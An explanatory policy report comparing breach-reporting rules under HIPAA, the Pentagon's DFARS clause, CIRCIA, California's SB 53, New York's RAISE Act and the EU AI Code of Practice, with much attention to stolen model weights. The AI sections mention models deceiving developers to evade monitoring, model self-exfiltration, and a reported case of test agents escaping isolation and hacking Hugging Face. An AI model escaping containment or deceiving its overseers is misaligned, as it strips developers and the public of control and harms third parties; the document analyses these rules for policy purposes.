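The hospital's deadline is 1 January 2027, counting from the technician's discovery. If its monitoring software had flagged the new account on 23 October and nobody had read the alert, HHS could argue that a diligent hospital would have known that day. The deadline would then be 22 December.

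### Ransomware

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand money for the key. According to ArentFox Schiff's *OCR’s HIPAA Guidance on Ransomware Expands Traditional Interpretation of ‘Breach’*, many in the health sector did not consider this a breach, because the attacker often seemed to lock the files without reading them. HHS rejected that view in guidance that the American Hospital Association reported in July 2016 (AHA, 2016).

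HHS reasons that someone who encrypts a hospital's files has taken control of them and therefore "acquired" the information. It considers this a disclosure that the privacy rule does not permit, so the presumption of a breach applies even if there is no sign that the attacker copied anything. Sophos confirmed data theft in only about half of its ransomware cases, so the guidance extends the rule to many attacks in which nobody has established a theft.

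A hospital can rebut the presumption with technical evidence. If investigators identify the exact variant of the ransomware, they may be able to show that it has no code for sending files out. Network records may show whether it tried to contact the attacker's servers. Good backups help with the fourth factor because the hospital can restore damaged records, but they don't remove any copies the attacker has taken. HHS adds that a high risk of the data becoming unavailable or corrupted may itself indicate a compromise.

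### Change Healthcare, 2024 to 2025

Change Healthcare, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, handles patient data for care providers and insurers across the United States. ALPHV, the gang that had reported MeridianLink to the SEC three months earlier, claimed responsibility for a ransomware attack on Change Healthcare in February 2024. According to HIPAA Journal, the intruders got in through a remote access service that did not require a second form of identification.

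The table combines dates from ASHE's *Reports*, AHA's *OCR launches webpage with HIPAA FAQs on Change Healthcare cyberattack* (2024) and HHS's *Change Healthcare Cybersecurity Incident Frequently Asked Questions*.

| Date | Days since the attack | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 21 February 2024 | 0 | Ransomware attack |
| 19 April 2024 | 58 | HHS states that nobody has announced a breach |
| June 2024 | 101 to 130 | Change begins notifying customers whose patient data the attackers stole |
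| 19 July 2024 | 149 | Change reports a breach to HHS, affecting 500 people |
| 22 October 2024 | 244 | Change tells HHS that it has sent about 100 million notices |
| 24 January 2025 | 338 | Change reports about 130 million notices and 190 million people affected |
| 31 July 2025 | 526 | Change reports about 192.7 million people affected |

The figure of 500 was a placeholder that Change used while it was still counting the people affected. It is the smallest number that puts a breach on HHS's public list. HHS tells organisations that are unsure of the number to give an estimate and correct it later. HHS had already called the attack's impact unprecedented, so 500 was hardly a realistic estimate, but it did put the breach on record. Anyone who relied on the published number that summer would have greatly underestimated one of the largest breaches in American history.

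HHS confirmed that the 2016 guidance applied to this attack, so a breach was presumed once the attackers had encrypted patient data. AHIMA, an association of health records professionals, noted that Change's own deadline ran from the date it discovered the breach. If that was the day of the attack, its 60 days to notify its customers ended on 21 April, before the first notices in June. In March 2024, HHS opened an investigation into whether a breach had occurred and whether the companies had complied with HIPAA.

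The hospitals and doctors who used Change were responsible for notifying their patients, but only Change could tell them which patients were affected. HHS decided that their 60 days would not start until Change or UnitedHealth had given them the information they needed. This was fair to the hospitals, but it left patients with no fixed date for being told. Even in an ordinary case, a contractor may take up to 60 days to tell a hospital, and the hospital may take up to 60 more to tell its patients. HHS reminds contractors not to delay their first notice while they gather details, which they can send later.

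The case also shows that a criminal's promise to delete data is weak evidence under the fourth factor. UnitedHealth paid $22 million to have the stolen data deleted. ALPHV then shut down without paying its partner in the attack. The partner had kept a copy of the data and took it to another gang, which demanded a second ransom.

The presumption established early that Change probably had a reportable breach, but it could not speed up Change's count of the victims. *Investor suit says UnitedHealth ignored governance, cybersecurity gaps for years* (Hughes, 2026) reports that two shareholder groups have since sued UnitedHealth, alleging among other things that it ignored the security lapses that led to the attack.

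### Whether the presumption produces useless notices

A rule that counts missing evidence against the organisation will produce some notices about thefts that never happened. If 25 hospitals each had an 8% chance of theft and all of them notified, about two of the notices would concern real thefts. By the threshold formula, notifying at that probability is worthwhile only if the benefit of a needed notice is at least 11.5 times the harm of a needless one.

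That ratio depends on what the patient can do. Someone whose social security number is at risk can block new loans in their name, so a warning is valuable even if theft is unlikely, but a patient whose psychiatric history is at risk can do little except worry. The rule requires notice in both cases unless the organisation shows a low probability of compromise. A mental health provider asked for an exception where notice was likely to cause a patient substantial harm. HHS refused, although it allows a provider to call the patient before the letter arrives.

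HHS's warning about anxiety and apathy is plausible, but its preamble cites no measurements of either. The number of notices has certainly become very large. Change's final count is more than half the US population, and *DentaQuest breach exposes data of 15M people, a record this year* (Hughes, 2026) describes another breach that would once have been exceptionally large. Many Americans have presumably received several such letters and learn less from each new one. Both were real breaches, however, so their size does not show how many notices the presumption itself adds.

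Breach notification probably also costs organisations more than HHS expected. In 2013 HHS estimated the cost at $14.5 million a year across 19,000 organisations. At 50 cents each, the 130 million notices that Change had sent by January 2025 would alone have cost $65 million.

In return, the presumption gives organisations a reason to keep good logs. If the hospital in the example had kept complete logs, and they had shown that the intruder opened only 300 records, it could have written to 300 people instead of 80,000.

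This incentive has two weaknesses. First, an organisation with poor monitoring may never notice the intruder and so have nothing to assess. The diligence standard addresses this in principle, but HHS can apply it only after learning of the breach another way. Second, the organisation judges its own evidence and keeps the result in its own files. HHS declined to require an independent assessor, so an organisation that calls a 26% risk "low" may never have to defend that decision.

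### The M.D. Anderson ruling

The presumption depends on HHS's broad view of what counts as a disclosure, and a federal appeals court has rejected part of that view. The University of Texas M.D. Anderson Cancer Center lost three unencrypted devices in 2012 and 2013. A thief took a laptop with data on 29,021 people, and a trainee and a visiting researcher each lost a USB drive. The two drives held data on about 5,600 more people. The centre reported the losses to HHS, which fined it $4,348,000 for failing to encrypt the data and for disclosing it.

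The Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, cancelled the fine on 14 January 2021. Judge Oldham (2021), in *University of Texas M.D. Anderson Cancer Center v. HHS*, gave four independent reasons, including the following three. The regulation required only "a mechanism" for encryption, and the centre had one, even if three people had not used it. HHS had not penalised other organisations for similar losses, including one that lost data on more than 33,000 patients. The fine also exceeded the legal maximum of $100,000 a year for each type of violation.

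The remaining reason concerned disclosure. HHS had argued that an organisation discloses information whenever it loses control of it. The court held that disclosure requires an act by the organisation, so having information stolen does not count. It also held that HHS must prove that someone outside the organisation received the information. HHS conceded that it could not prove this, but objected that the requirement would make the rule hard to enforce. The court replied that HHS could propose a different regulation.

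The ruling concerns fines under the privacy rule and does not mention the definition of a breach, which is wider because it covers acquisition and access as well as use and disclosure. A thief who opens a stolen laptop has acquired the information whether or not the hospital "disclosed" it. The burden of proof also differs. HHS expects a hospital that loses an unencrypted USB drive to notify its patients unless the hospital can show a low probability of compromise, but to fine the hospital for disclosing the same data, HHS must prove, at least in the Fifth Circuit, that an outsider received it.

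The ruling could still weaken the presumption. In 2013 HHS wrote that "use" and "disclosure" already covered "acquisition" and "access", and its ransomware guidance relies on the idea that an attacker who seizes files causes a disclosure. A hospital could argue that, if theft is not a disclosure, a ransomware attack does not trigger the presumption. HHS could answer that Congress included "unauthorized acquisition" in the HITECH Act's definition of a breach, which would make little sense if theft did not count. HHS still applied the guidance to Change Healthcare three years after the ruling.

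## Confidential reports to government when a compromise is only possible

A US defence contractor that cannot rule out a theft of its files has to report to the Pentagon within 72 hours, and the public seldom hears of it. A 2022 law will create a comparable duty for companies in critical infrastructure, such as power, water and telecommunications, once the government finishes the rule implementing it. By contrast, a hospital that cannot rule out a theft of patient records usually has to write to its patients, and the larger cases go on a public list.

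### The defence clause

The Pentagon imposes its reporting duty through a standard contract clause, 252.204-7012 in its procurement regulations (the DFARS). The clause protects "covered defense information", which is sensitive but unclassified information such as engineering data with a military use. It applies whether the Pentagon supplied the information or the contractor produced it while doing the work. Subcontractors who handle the information have the same duties.

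*252.204-7012 Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024) defines a compromise as a disclosure of information to unauthorised people, or a violation of a system's security policy in which disclosure, alteration, loss or copying "may have occurred". A contractor that knows its security policy was violated therefore doesn't also need to know that information was taken. Contractors must also report incidents that have only a "potentially adverse effect" on a covered system or the information in it.

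The clause sets no minimum probability. A defence contractor that knew an outsider had used an account with access to missile drawings would have to report a 30% chance of compromise and, on a literal reading, even a 5% chance. Under the GDPR, the European retailer that put the chance of a breach at 30% could choose not to report it.

A contractor has more room to argue about when the 72 hours begin. They run from the discovery of an incident, and the clause does not define discovery. A contractor that notices an odd sign-in can argue that it has not discovered an incident until it knows the user was an outsider. Once it knows that, it gets no extra time to find out what the outsider copied.

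### Preserved evidence and the Pentagon's own assessment

The contractor must search for signs of compromise, including on other parts of its network that the intruder may have reached. It must also keep images (complete copies) of every system it knows to be affected, and relevant records of network traffic, for at least 90 days after it submits the report.

Suppose a contractor discovers at 09:00 on Monday 2 November 2026 that an outsider has been using a server that holds covered drawings, and that some of the server's logs are missing. The report is due by 09:00 on Thursday 5 November. If the contractor files it that day, it must keep the images until at least 3 February 2027. Without this duty, a firewall that stores only seven days of records would have overwritten everything from before the discovery by 9 November. The duty cannot recover records that had already expired, so it helps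 less if the outsider first got in a year earlier.

The contractor must also hand over any malware it isolates and, on request, give the Pentagon access to anything else needed for forensic analysis. The Pentagon can then assess the damage itself. Under its internal procedures, *PGI 204.73*, a contracting officer requests the images in writing if the office that ordered the work wants them, and that office writes a closing report once the assessment is complete. The Pentagon need not accept a contractor's statement that it found no sign of theft, whereas a hospital judges its own evidence under HIPAA and may never have to show anyone the result. But the clause does not expressly require the contractor to update its first report, so what the Pentagon learns later depends largely on whether officials ask for more.

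Contractors may worry that reporting will count against them. The Office of the Assistant Secretary of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026) forbids officials from treating a report, by itself, as evidence of inadequate security. Officials may still ask how the contractor had implemented the required security measures, so reporting does not give the contractor immunity.

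The same document is part of a reorganisation that moved the surrounding rules from subpart 204.73 of the DFARS to section 240.370 in February 2026. The reporting clause kept its number and requirements, according to Miles & Stockbridge's *DoD Reorganizes Cybersecurity Clauses in Follow up to FAR 'Overhaul'*. In July the Pentagon suspended the next phase of its certification programme for contractors' security. Contractors may assess themselves for now, but they must still report incidents. Starks (2026) reported in *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data are nearing the finish* that rules for contractors handling sensitive unclassified information for other federal agencies, also with a 72-hour deadline, were close to completion in October.

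### How well contractors report

GAO examined the contractors' reports in GAO's *DOD Cybersecurity* (2022). The Pentagon's Cyber Crime Center, which receives them, had more than 1,500 mandatory reports from 2015 to 2021, according to Federal News Network. HSToday gives GAO's estimates of their quality:

| Finding | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| Sent more than four days after discovery | 51% |
| Sent more than 20 days after discovery | 20% |
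| Outcome unknown (successful compromise or failed attempt) | 55% |
| Effect on covered defence information unknown | 21% |
| No clear answer on whether military programmes or systems were involved | 20% |

Late reports are a plain failure, since the deadline is three days. Reports with unknown outcomes are harder to judge. Officials at the Cyber Crime Center told GAO that companies often cannot determine the outcome within three days. Because contractors must report when copying "may have occurred", many reports should have an unknown outcome, and having almost none would suggest that contractors were waiting for proof.

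During the SolarWinds attacks, several defence companies found the malicious code on their systems but did not report it, because they had not seen it run or seen data leave. The clause appears to cover this situation, since it includes a "potentially adverse effect". In practice, the companies had applied a higher threshold than their contracts set, and the Pentagon lost early evidence of a large espionage campaign.

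The total is also low, at about 214 reports a year. GAO (2026) puts the number of companies that supply the Pentagon at roughly 200,000, which means about one report a year for every thousand companies. Many of them hold no covered information and have nothing to report, but the rate still suggests that many intrusions go unnoticed or unreported.

GAO recommended that the Pentagon encourage fuller and faster reporting. GAO has since closed the recommendation, citing contractor briefings that began in May 2023 and free security services for eligible companies. It gave no new figures on whether reports now arrive on time.

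### The 2022 Act and its unfinished rule

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) requires companies to report a substantial incident to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it, as Alston & Bird explain. These duties take effect only once CISA issues a final rule. The agency published a proposal in April 2024 and missed its legal deadline of October 2025. It then aimed for May 2026, but was still holding public meetings on the proposal in June.

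CISA sent a final rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. Mascellino (2026) reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* that the review was still pending on 10 November, and that only federal civilian agencies then had to report to CISA. The final text is not public and may differ a good deal from the proposal. Mayer Brown (2026) reported that many commenters wanted a narrower scope and a lighter burden, and that CISA invited more advice on both in February. In Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026), National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross stressed the effort to fit the rule to existing requirements.

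The 2024 proposal would cover any company in the 16 critical infrastructure sectors that is too large to count as a small business, along with smaller companies that meet a test specific to their sector. CISA estimated that it would cover about 316,000 organisations.

An incident would be substantial if it caused a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability in the company's systems, seriously affected the safety of its operations, or disrupted its business. Unauthorised access alone would be enough if the intruder came in through a cloud provider, a similar supplier or a tampered product. CISA's examples include a corrupted software update that gives someone access to business systems, even if no data is known to have been stolen. The defence companies that waited after finding the SolarWinds code would have had less excuse under this wording.

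Whether a company has to report a possible theft could therefore depend on how the intruder got in. Suppose two companies each estimate a 30% chance that an intruder copied their most valuable files. At the first, the intruder got in through the company's cloud provider, so the company must report the access whether or not any files were copied. At the second, the intruder used an employee's stolen password. That company must report only if it reasonably believes it has suffered a substantial loss of confidentiality or one of the other effects, and it could argue that 30% is too low to support that belief.

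"Reasonable belief" has no numerical threshold. CISA wrote in its proposal that a company might need some preliminary analysis before reaching that belief, but that this should take hours, not days, and that technical staff, not executives, would normally do it. This is stricter than the EU's "short period of investigation" and would stop a company from waiting for its board to meet.

The Act has a firmer duty to update than the defence clause. A company must promptly send a supplemental report when substantial new or different information emerges, until it tells CISA that the incident is over and fully resolved. The proposal would also require the company to keep relevant data for two years after its last required report. The duty to update could still end without the company ever learning what the intruder took, if the company resolves the incident and tells CISA so.

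In exchange, the Act limits what others can do with a report. The public cannot obtain it under freedom of information law, and litigants cannot use it as evidence. Regulators generally may not base an enforcement action on information they have only from the report. These protections don't extend to the underlying facts, so a customer can still sue over the breach. CISA can demand information from a company it suspects of hiding an incident, and can then issue a subpoena. Under the proposal, a company that answers only a subpoena would lose the protections.

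Until the rule takes effect, companies can report to CISA voluntarily, and a separate federal programme can protect what they submit from disclosure.

### What secrecy buys and what it costs

The strongest argument for confidential reports is that a false alarm does little harm, so a report is worth making at a much lower probability of theft than a public disclosure would be. Requiring reports of copying that "may have occurred" makes sense when only a few officials see them, but would be hard to defend if every such report went to investors.

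Officials can also act on an incomplete report. The State Department's private call to Microsoft in 2023 led to the discovery of 21 more victims. Chris Butera of CISA likewise argues that government can use one company's report to "warn potential targets". The defence clause allows the Pentagon to share reported information with affected organisations and other defence companies, while limiting what it reveals about the contractor. An intruder does not learn of a confidential report from the news, so investigators can keep watching. On this point, the banks' complaint that public filings undercut confidential ones is sound.

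It is less clear that secrecy makes companies report sooner. Half of the defence reports took more than four days. Companies filing publicly under Item 1.05 took only slightly longer, with a median of 4.5 business days, or about six calendar days. The two groups differ too much for a fair test, since the public filers are listed companies with serious incidents and many defence suppliers are small. Still, contractors often missed their three-day deadline even though they could report confidentially.

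Confidential reporting harms people who never see the report. Shareholders keep trading at a price that does not reflect the theft. Customers cannot take precautions unless officials choose to warn them, and neither can a rival that the same intruder is about to attack. These harms are smaller where other laws still require disclosure. The defence clause leaves other reporting duties in place, so a listed contractor must also file with the SEC if the incident is material.

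An employee of IEH Corporation, a defence supplier, fell for a fraudulent email, and an attacker got into a mailbox, possibly exposing engineering documents and export-controlled information. IEH found no evidence of theft. Redspin's *How Many DIB Cyber Incidents Go Unreported* (2026) points out that the public knows about the intrusion because IEH described it in an SEC filing. Redspin sells security services to defence suppliers and has an interest in alarming them, but it is right that a privately held supplier could have had the same intrusion without anyone outside government hearing of it.

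Outsiders also cannot check whether the system works. According to GAO, the Cyber Crime Center stores contractors' reports in a secret database and lists known thefts in an annual report on a classified network. The detailed figures on late reports exist because GAO had access, and they stop at 2021. The 2022 Act partly addresses this problem by requiring CISA to publish anonymised findings every quarter. The Pentagon could publish similar statistics on how many reports arrived late and how many ended without an answer, without revealing much that is secret.

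### Which AI developers would have to report

The defence clause applies to an AI developer through its contracts and does not mention model weights. The weights of a general commercial model are not normally covered defence information, because the developer did not make them for the Pentagon. The weights of a version trained on controlled military data might be, but the clause does not specify whether weights count as software, a data set or neither.

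The location of the weights may matter more than their legal category. If they are stored on a system that also holds covered information, an intrusion into that system is reportable even if the intruder wanted only the weights. A developer that keeps its military work on a separate network might not have to report a suspected theft of its main model to the Pentagon under the clause.

| Developer | Defence clause | 2022 Act, as proposed in 2024 |
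|---|---|---|
| Large, with no government customers | Does not apply | Probably applies through the information technology sector |
| Sells the Pentagon only an unmodified product | Does not apply if the contract is solely for off-the-shelf items | Probably applies |
| Adapts a model using controlled military data | Applies to systems that hold the data | Probably applies |
| Small start-up with no government customers | Does not apply | Probably does not apply, unless it meets a sector test |

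Two points in the middle column are uncertain. The off-the-shelf exemption was written with products in mind, and a model that the customer uses over the internet looks more like a service. The Pentagon also buys AI through agreements outside the normal procurement regulations, such as the $200 million prototype agreement it gave OpenAI in June 2025. The clause binds a developer under such an agreement only if the two sides include it.

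Developers cleared to handle classified information have a broader duty. GAO notes that cleared contractors must promptly report actual, probable or "possible" espionage on both classified and unclassified systems. A cleared developer that suspected a foreign state of copying its weights would probably have to report it even if no military data was involved.

The right-hand column depends on the final rule. None of the 16 sectors is artificial intelligence. The leading developers are far too large to be small businesses, so whether the proposal covers them depends mainly on whether CISA places them in the information technology sector. That seems likely for companies that sell software and computing services. If the final rule drops the size test in response to the complaints about scope, a developer might be covered only if it supplies the federal government or meets another sector test.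 Under some newer AI laws, incident reports also go to officials, but as of early December 2026 a developer without defence work, a security clearance or another regulated business has no general federal duty to tell the government in confidence that its weights may have been stolen.

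## AI laws that mention model weights: California, New York and the EU

A developer with no federal duty to report a possible theft of its weights may still have to report it under state or European law. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice that supplements the EU's AI Act all list unauthorised copying of model weights as a reportable incident. But in California and New York, the copying must be reported only if it has led to death or injury, so most thefts would fall outside both laws.

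### SB 53 and the condition of injury

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and its reporting duty took effect on 1 January 2026. The law applies to frontier developers, meaning those that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report any "critical safety incident". The enacted text defines four kinds of incident, according to AGORA's unofficial copy, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

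| Critical safety incident | Must harm have occurred? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to, modification of or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights | Yes, death or bodily injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk (one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage) | Yes |
| Loss of control of a frontier model | Yes, death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this | No, but the deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk |

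The weights clause covers "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" weights only if this "results in death or bodily injury". Access, modification and exfiltration share one object in that sentence, so the condition applies to all three. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, also count three of the four categories as requiring actual harm.

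Suppose thieves copy a model's weights in March 2027 and the developer confirms the theft in June. Nobody has been hurt, so the developer doesn't have to report it. In February 2028 someone uses the stolen model to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. In August investigators trace the attack to the stolen copy and tell the developer. Its reporting period starts only then, 14 months after it confirmed the theft. If investigators didn't trace the attack to the copy, the developer would never have to report the theft. Even in August it could argue that the theft did not "result in" a death that somebody else caused with the copy.

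SB 53 might treat a model that copied its own weights out of the developer's systems differently. If the model deceived the developer to do so, the escape could fall into the fourth category, which does not require injury. So when no one is injured, SB 53 could require the developer to report a model's escape but not a spy's theft, although the weights would be outside the developer's control in both cases.

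### Clocks, confidentiality and penalties in California

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. This still leaves a gap for stolen weights, because the 24-hour duty applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents. On a literal reading, a developer that learned a thief was about to use its weights in a deadly attack would have no duty under SB 53 to warn anyone until somebody had been hurt.

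The report gives the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a brief description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. A developer that learns more afterwards "may" amend its report but does not have to, so the first report can remain incomplete.

The public cannot obtain the reports under California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services and the state's Attorney General may pass them to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. According to CalMatters (2025), even the versions lawmakers see may have parts removed as trade secrets.

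Large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, face a fine of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if they fail to report. Only the Attorney General can sue. For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine for one violation is 0.01% of that revenue. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the law sets no fine for failing to do so.

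Other parts of SB 53 bear indirectly on a silent theft. A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework that includes how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer, and the state can fine it for not following the framework. If the developer promised there to report thefts of weights, it would take on a duty that the incident clause does not impose. Frontier developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that knew its weights had been stolen could stay silent, but it would risk breaking the law if it kept telling the public they were secure.

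The chapter that protects whistleblowers has a wider definition of a critical safety incident, which includes thefts of weights that result in "damage to, or loss of, property". A stolen trade secret might count as lost property, although a fall in the value of a company's shares does not. This definition only helps determine which employees the chapter protects (those responsible for managing the risk of such incidents). It doesn't require the developer to report anything. A security engineer who knew of a silent theft could safely tell the Attorney General if they had reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities posed a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk, or that the company had broken the law.

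### How New York narrowed the RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a broader duty in June 2025 in the original RAISE Act. According to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, the Act defined a safety incident as an event giving "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", such as the compromise or release of model weights. Mondaq's *New York’s RAISE Act* also lists unauthorised access to weights as an example.

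Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, after agreeing with lawmakers to amend it heavily. The amendment, published by the New York State Senate, repeals the original article and replaces it with a new one. According to Arnold and Llerena, the new version and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, both define a critical safety incident in the same words as California's law.

| | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | RAISE Act as amended in 2026 |
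|---|---|---|
| When a theft of weights counts | It gives demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm | It results in death or bodily injury |
| Clock | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| What starts the clock | Learning of the incident, or of facts that support a reasonable belief that it occurred | A determination that the incident occurred, according to Hochul's signing memo |
| Recipient | Attorney General and the state's homeland security division | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
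| Effective date | Replaced before it took effect | 1 January 2027 |

The original version would probably have covered a confirmed theft of model weights even if it had harmed nobody. A thief with a frontier model's weights can remove its safeguards and run it unobserved, so a developer would find it hard to argue that the theft did not increase the risk of serious harm. Its coverage of an unconfirmed theft was less certain. Facts supporting a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred were enough to start the reporting period, but the incident also had to provide "demonstrable" evidence of increased risk, and a gap in the logs is weak evidence of that.

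Hochul's memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), describes a 72-hour reporting deadline that runs from "having made or reached the determination" that an incident has occurred. On that description, a reasonable belief no longer starts the 72 hours, and a developer can postpone its report by taking longer to decide, much as a company can under the SEC rule. For stolen weights, the new definition matters more than the new trigger, because the amended law doesn't cover a theft that has injured nobody, even if the developer is certain it happened.

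MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that the final law also dropped the original provisions on outside audits and whistleblowers, and lowered the fines. The four items that IRMI lists for a New York incident report are the same as California's. The two laws also use the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. New York's applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic institutions, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The geographical limit would exempt few leading developers, since a model with customers in New York presumably operates there.

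### Why the duty depends on harm, and the case against

In SB 53's findings, California's Legislature said it wanted developers to report incidents promptly so that public authorities would know of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety", without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. The findings do not explain why a theft of weights must injure someone before developers have to report it.

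The law's history is probably part of the explanation. In September 2024 Newsom vetoed an earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047, after eight members of Congress from California had called the risks behind it "hypothetical", as Mission Local recounts. Newsom then convened experts whose recommendations shaped SB 53. The experts favoured incident reporting but warned that "adverse events" would be hard to define clearly and that governments would need enough staff to monitor the reports, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025). A condition of death or injury answers all three concerns, because an injury is not hypothetical, is fairly easy to recognise, and should produce very few reports.

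The law also needed some limit, because "unauthorized access" to weights would otherwise include an engineer who opened a file on the wrong project. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover all security incidents at AI companies.

Arnold and Llerena reply that the limit is in the wrong place. They want developers to report the most serious kinds of event, including model theft, even when no harm has followed. They argue that if only deaths and vast damage are reportable, governments will learn little from the reports that they would not have learned anyway. They also object to making a report depend on facts that only an investigation could establish, because the report is supposed to help the government find those facts. They think a wide duty is reasonable if the reports stay short and confidential, and that narrower categories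 can be reserved for more demanding disclosures.

The threshold formula supports them on this point, because a false alarm in a short, confidential report does little harm. A report also becomes less useful with time. Once someone has been injured, officials have lost much of their chance to find the thief and prepare for misuse of the model.

The objection that reports would overload officials is weaker for model weights than for incidents in general. Very few companies train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a clause limited to confirmed or reasonably suspected exfiltration would exclude cases such as an engineer who merely has the wrong file. A harder problem is that the Office of Emergency Services may be unable to do much with such a report. Arnold and Llerena acknowledge that states often lack the expertise and resources for national security matters, and they want reports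 to reach the federal government, which SB 53 permits but does not require.

### The first public test, and what is known about reports

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped an isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody stole OpenAI's weights, but the case was the first well-known test of California's definition. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

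Since nobody had been hurt, only the category for deceptive models could have applied. Arnold and Llerena thought it arguable that the agents had deceived OpenAI and that the test had not been designed to provoke their behavior. But they doubted that the hack showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe, because the damage was limited. If a human intruder had stolen a developer's weights, this category would not even arguably apply.

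OpenAI responded by asking California to strengthen the law, which it had previously opposed. Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026) reports that the company wants SB 53 to cover models still in training or evaluation, and model conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise that party's confidential information. The amendment would address another incident like the one at Hugging Face, but not a theft from a developer, because it concerns what models do to outsiders.

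Newsom's administration published broader recommendations on 18 November that would "expand safety incident reporting" and let the state order the emergency shutdown of a model (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Whether a theft without injury becomes reportable will depend on the bills that follow these proposals. The announcement describes two recent AI safety bills as signed, SB 813 and AB 1405, which deal with independent verifiers and auditors. In *Trust but Verify*, a study of how to implement SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) also urge California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

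Nobody outside government can tell how many incidents developers have reported. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the web page with the state's confidential reporting portal, gives no figures. The law requires the office to produce annual summaries from 1 January 2027, but they will be anonymous and combined, without anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". A total of zero could mean either that no incident had met the definition or that developers had failed to report one. New York will have no reports under the RAISE Act before 2027.

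### The EU's AI Act and its code of practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are broadly the most capable ones. The European Commission's *Recital 115*, which explains these duties, says such a company should report a serious incident to the Commission and national authorities "without undue delay". It also lists unauthorised access among the dangers the company's security should guard against.

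The Act's definition of a serious incident, in Article 3(49), resembles the American ones in requiring harm. The incident must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of these results:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

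The list does not include theft of weights. A developer could argue that copying a file doesn't harm anyone's property, since the original is intact. A regulator could answer that a trade secret loses much of its value once somebody else has it.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published on 10 July 2025, is more specific. Independent experts drafted it for the Commission, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets a different deadline for each type of incident.

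| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The Code therefore sets a shorter deadline for reporting a theft of weights than for reporting a death, even if the theft hurt no one. It also names *self*-exfiltration, so the same five-day deadline applies if the model itself escapes. An American developer that has signed the Code could have to report a theft that hurt no one to the EU within a week of confirming it, but not to California or New York.

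The Code counts the days to its reporting deadline from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved in the incident. The company must report if it establishes, or suspects "with reasonable likelihood", that the model's involvement led to the breach. The Code doesn't specify a percentage for "reasonable likelihood".

This wording suits an attack carried out *with* a model better than a theft *of* one. When a model may have helped someone break into a company, the breach is clear and only the model's contribution is in doubt, whereas in a suspected theft of weights it is uncertain whether anyone copied them. A cautious company would apply "reasonable likelihood" to that question too, and might report at a 30% chance of theft. A less cautious one could insist that it is not yet "aware" of any exfiltration, much as a company can under the GDPR.

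After the initial report, the Code requires a company to send updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The reports must cover the timeline, the harm, the chain of events, the company's corrective measures and the root cause.

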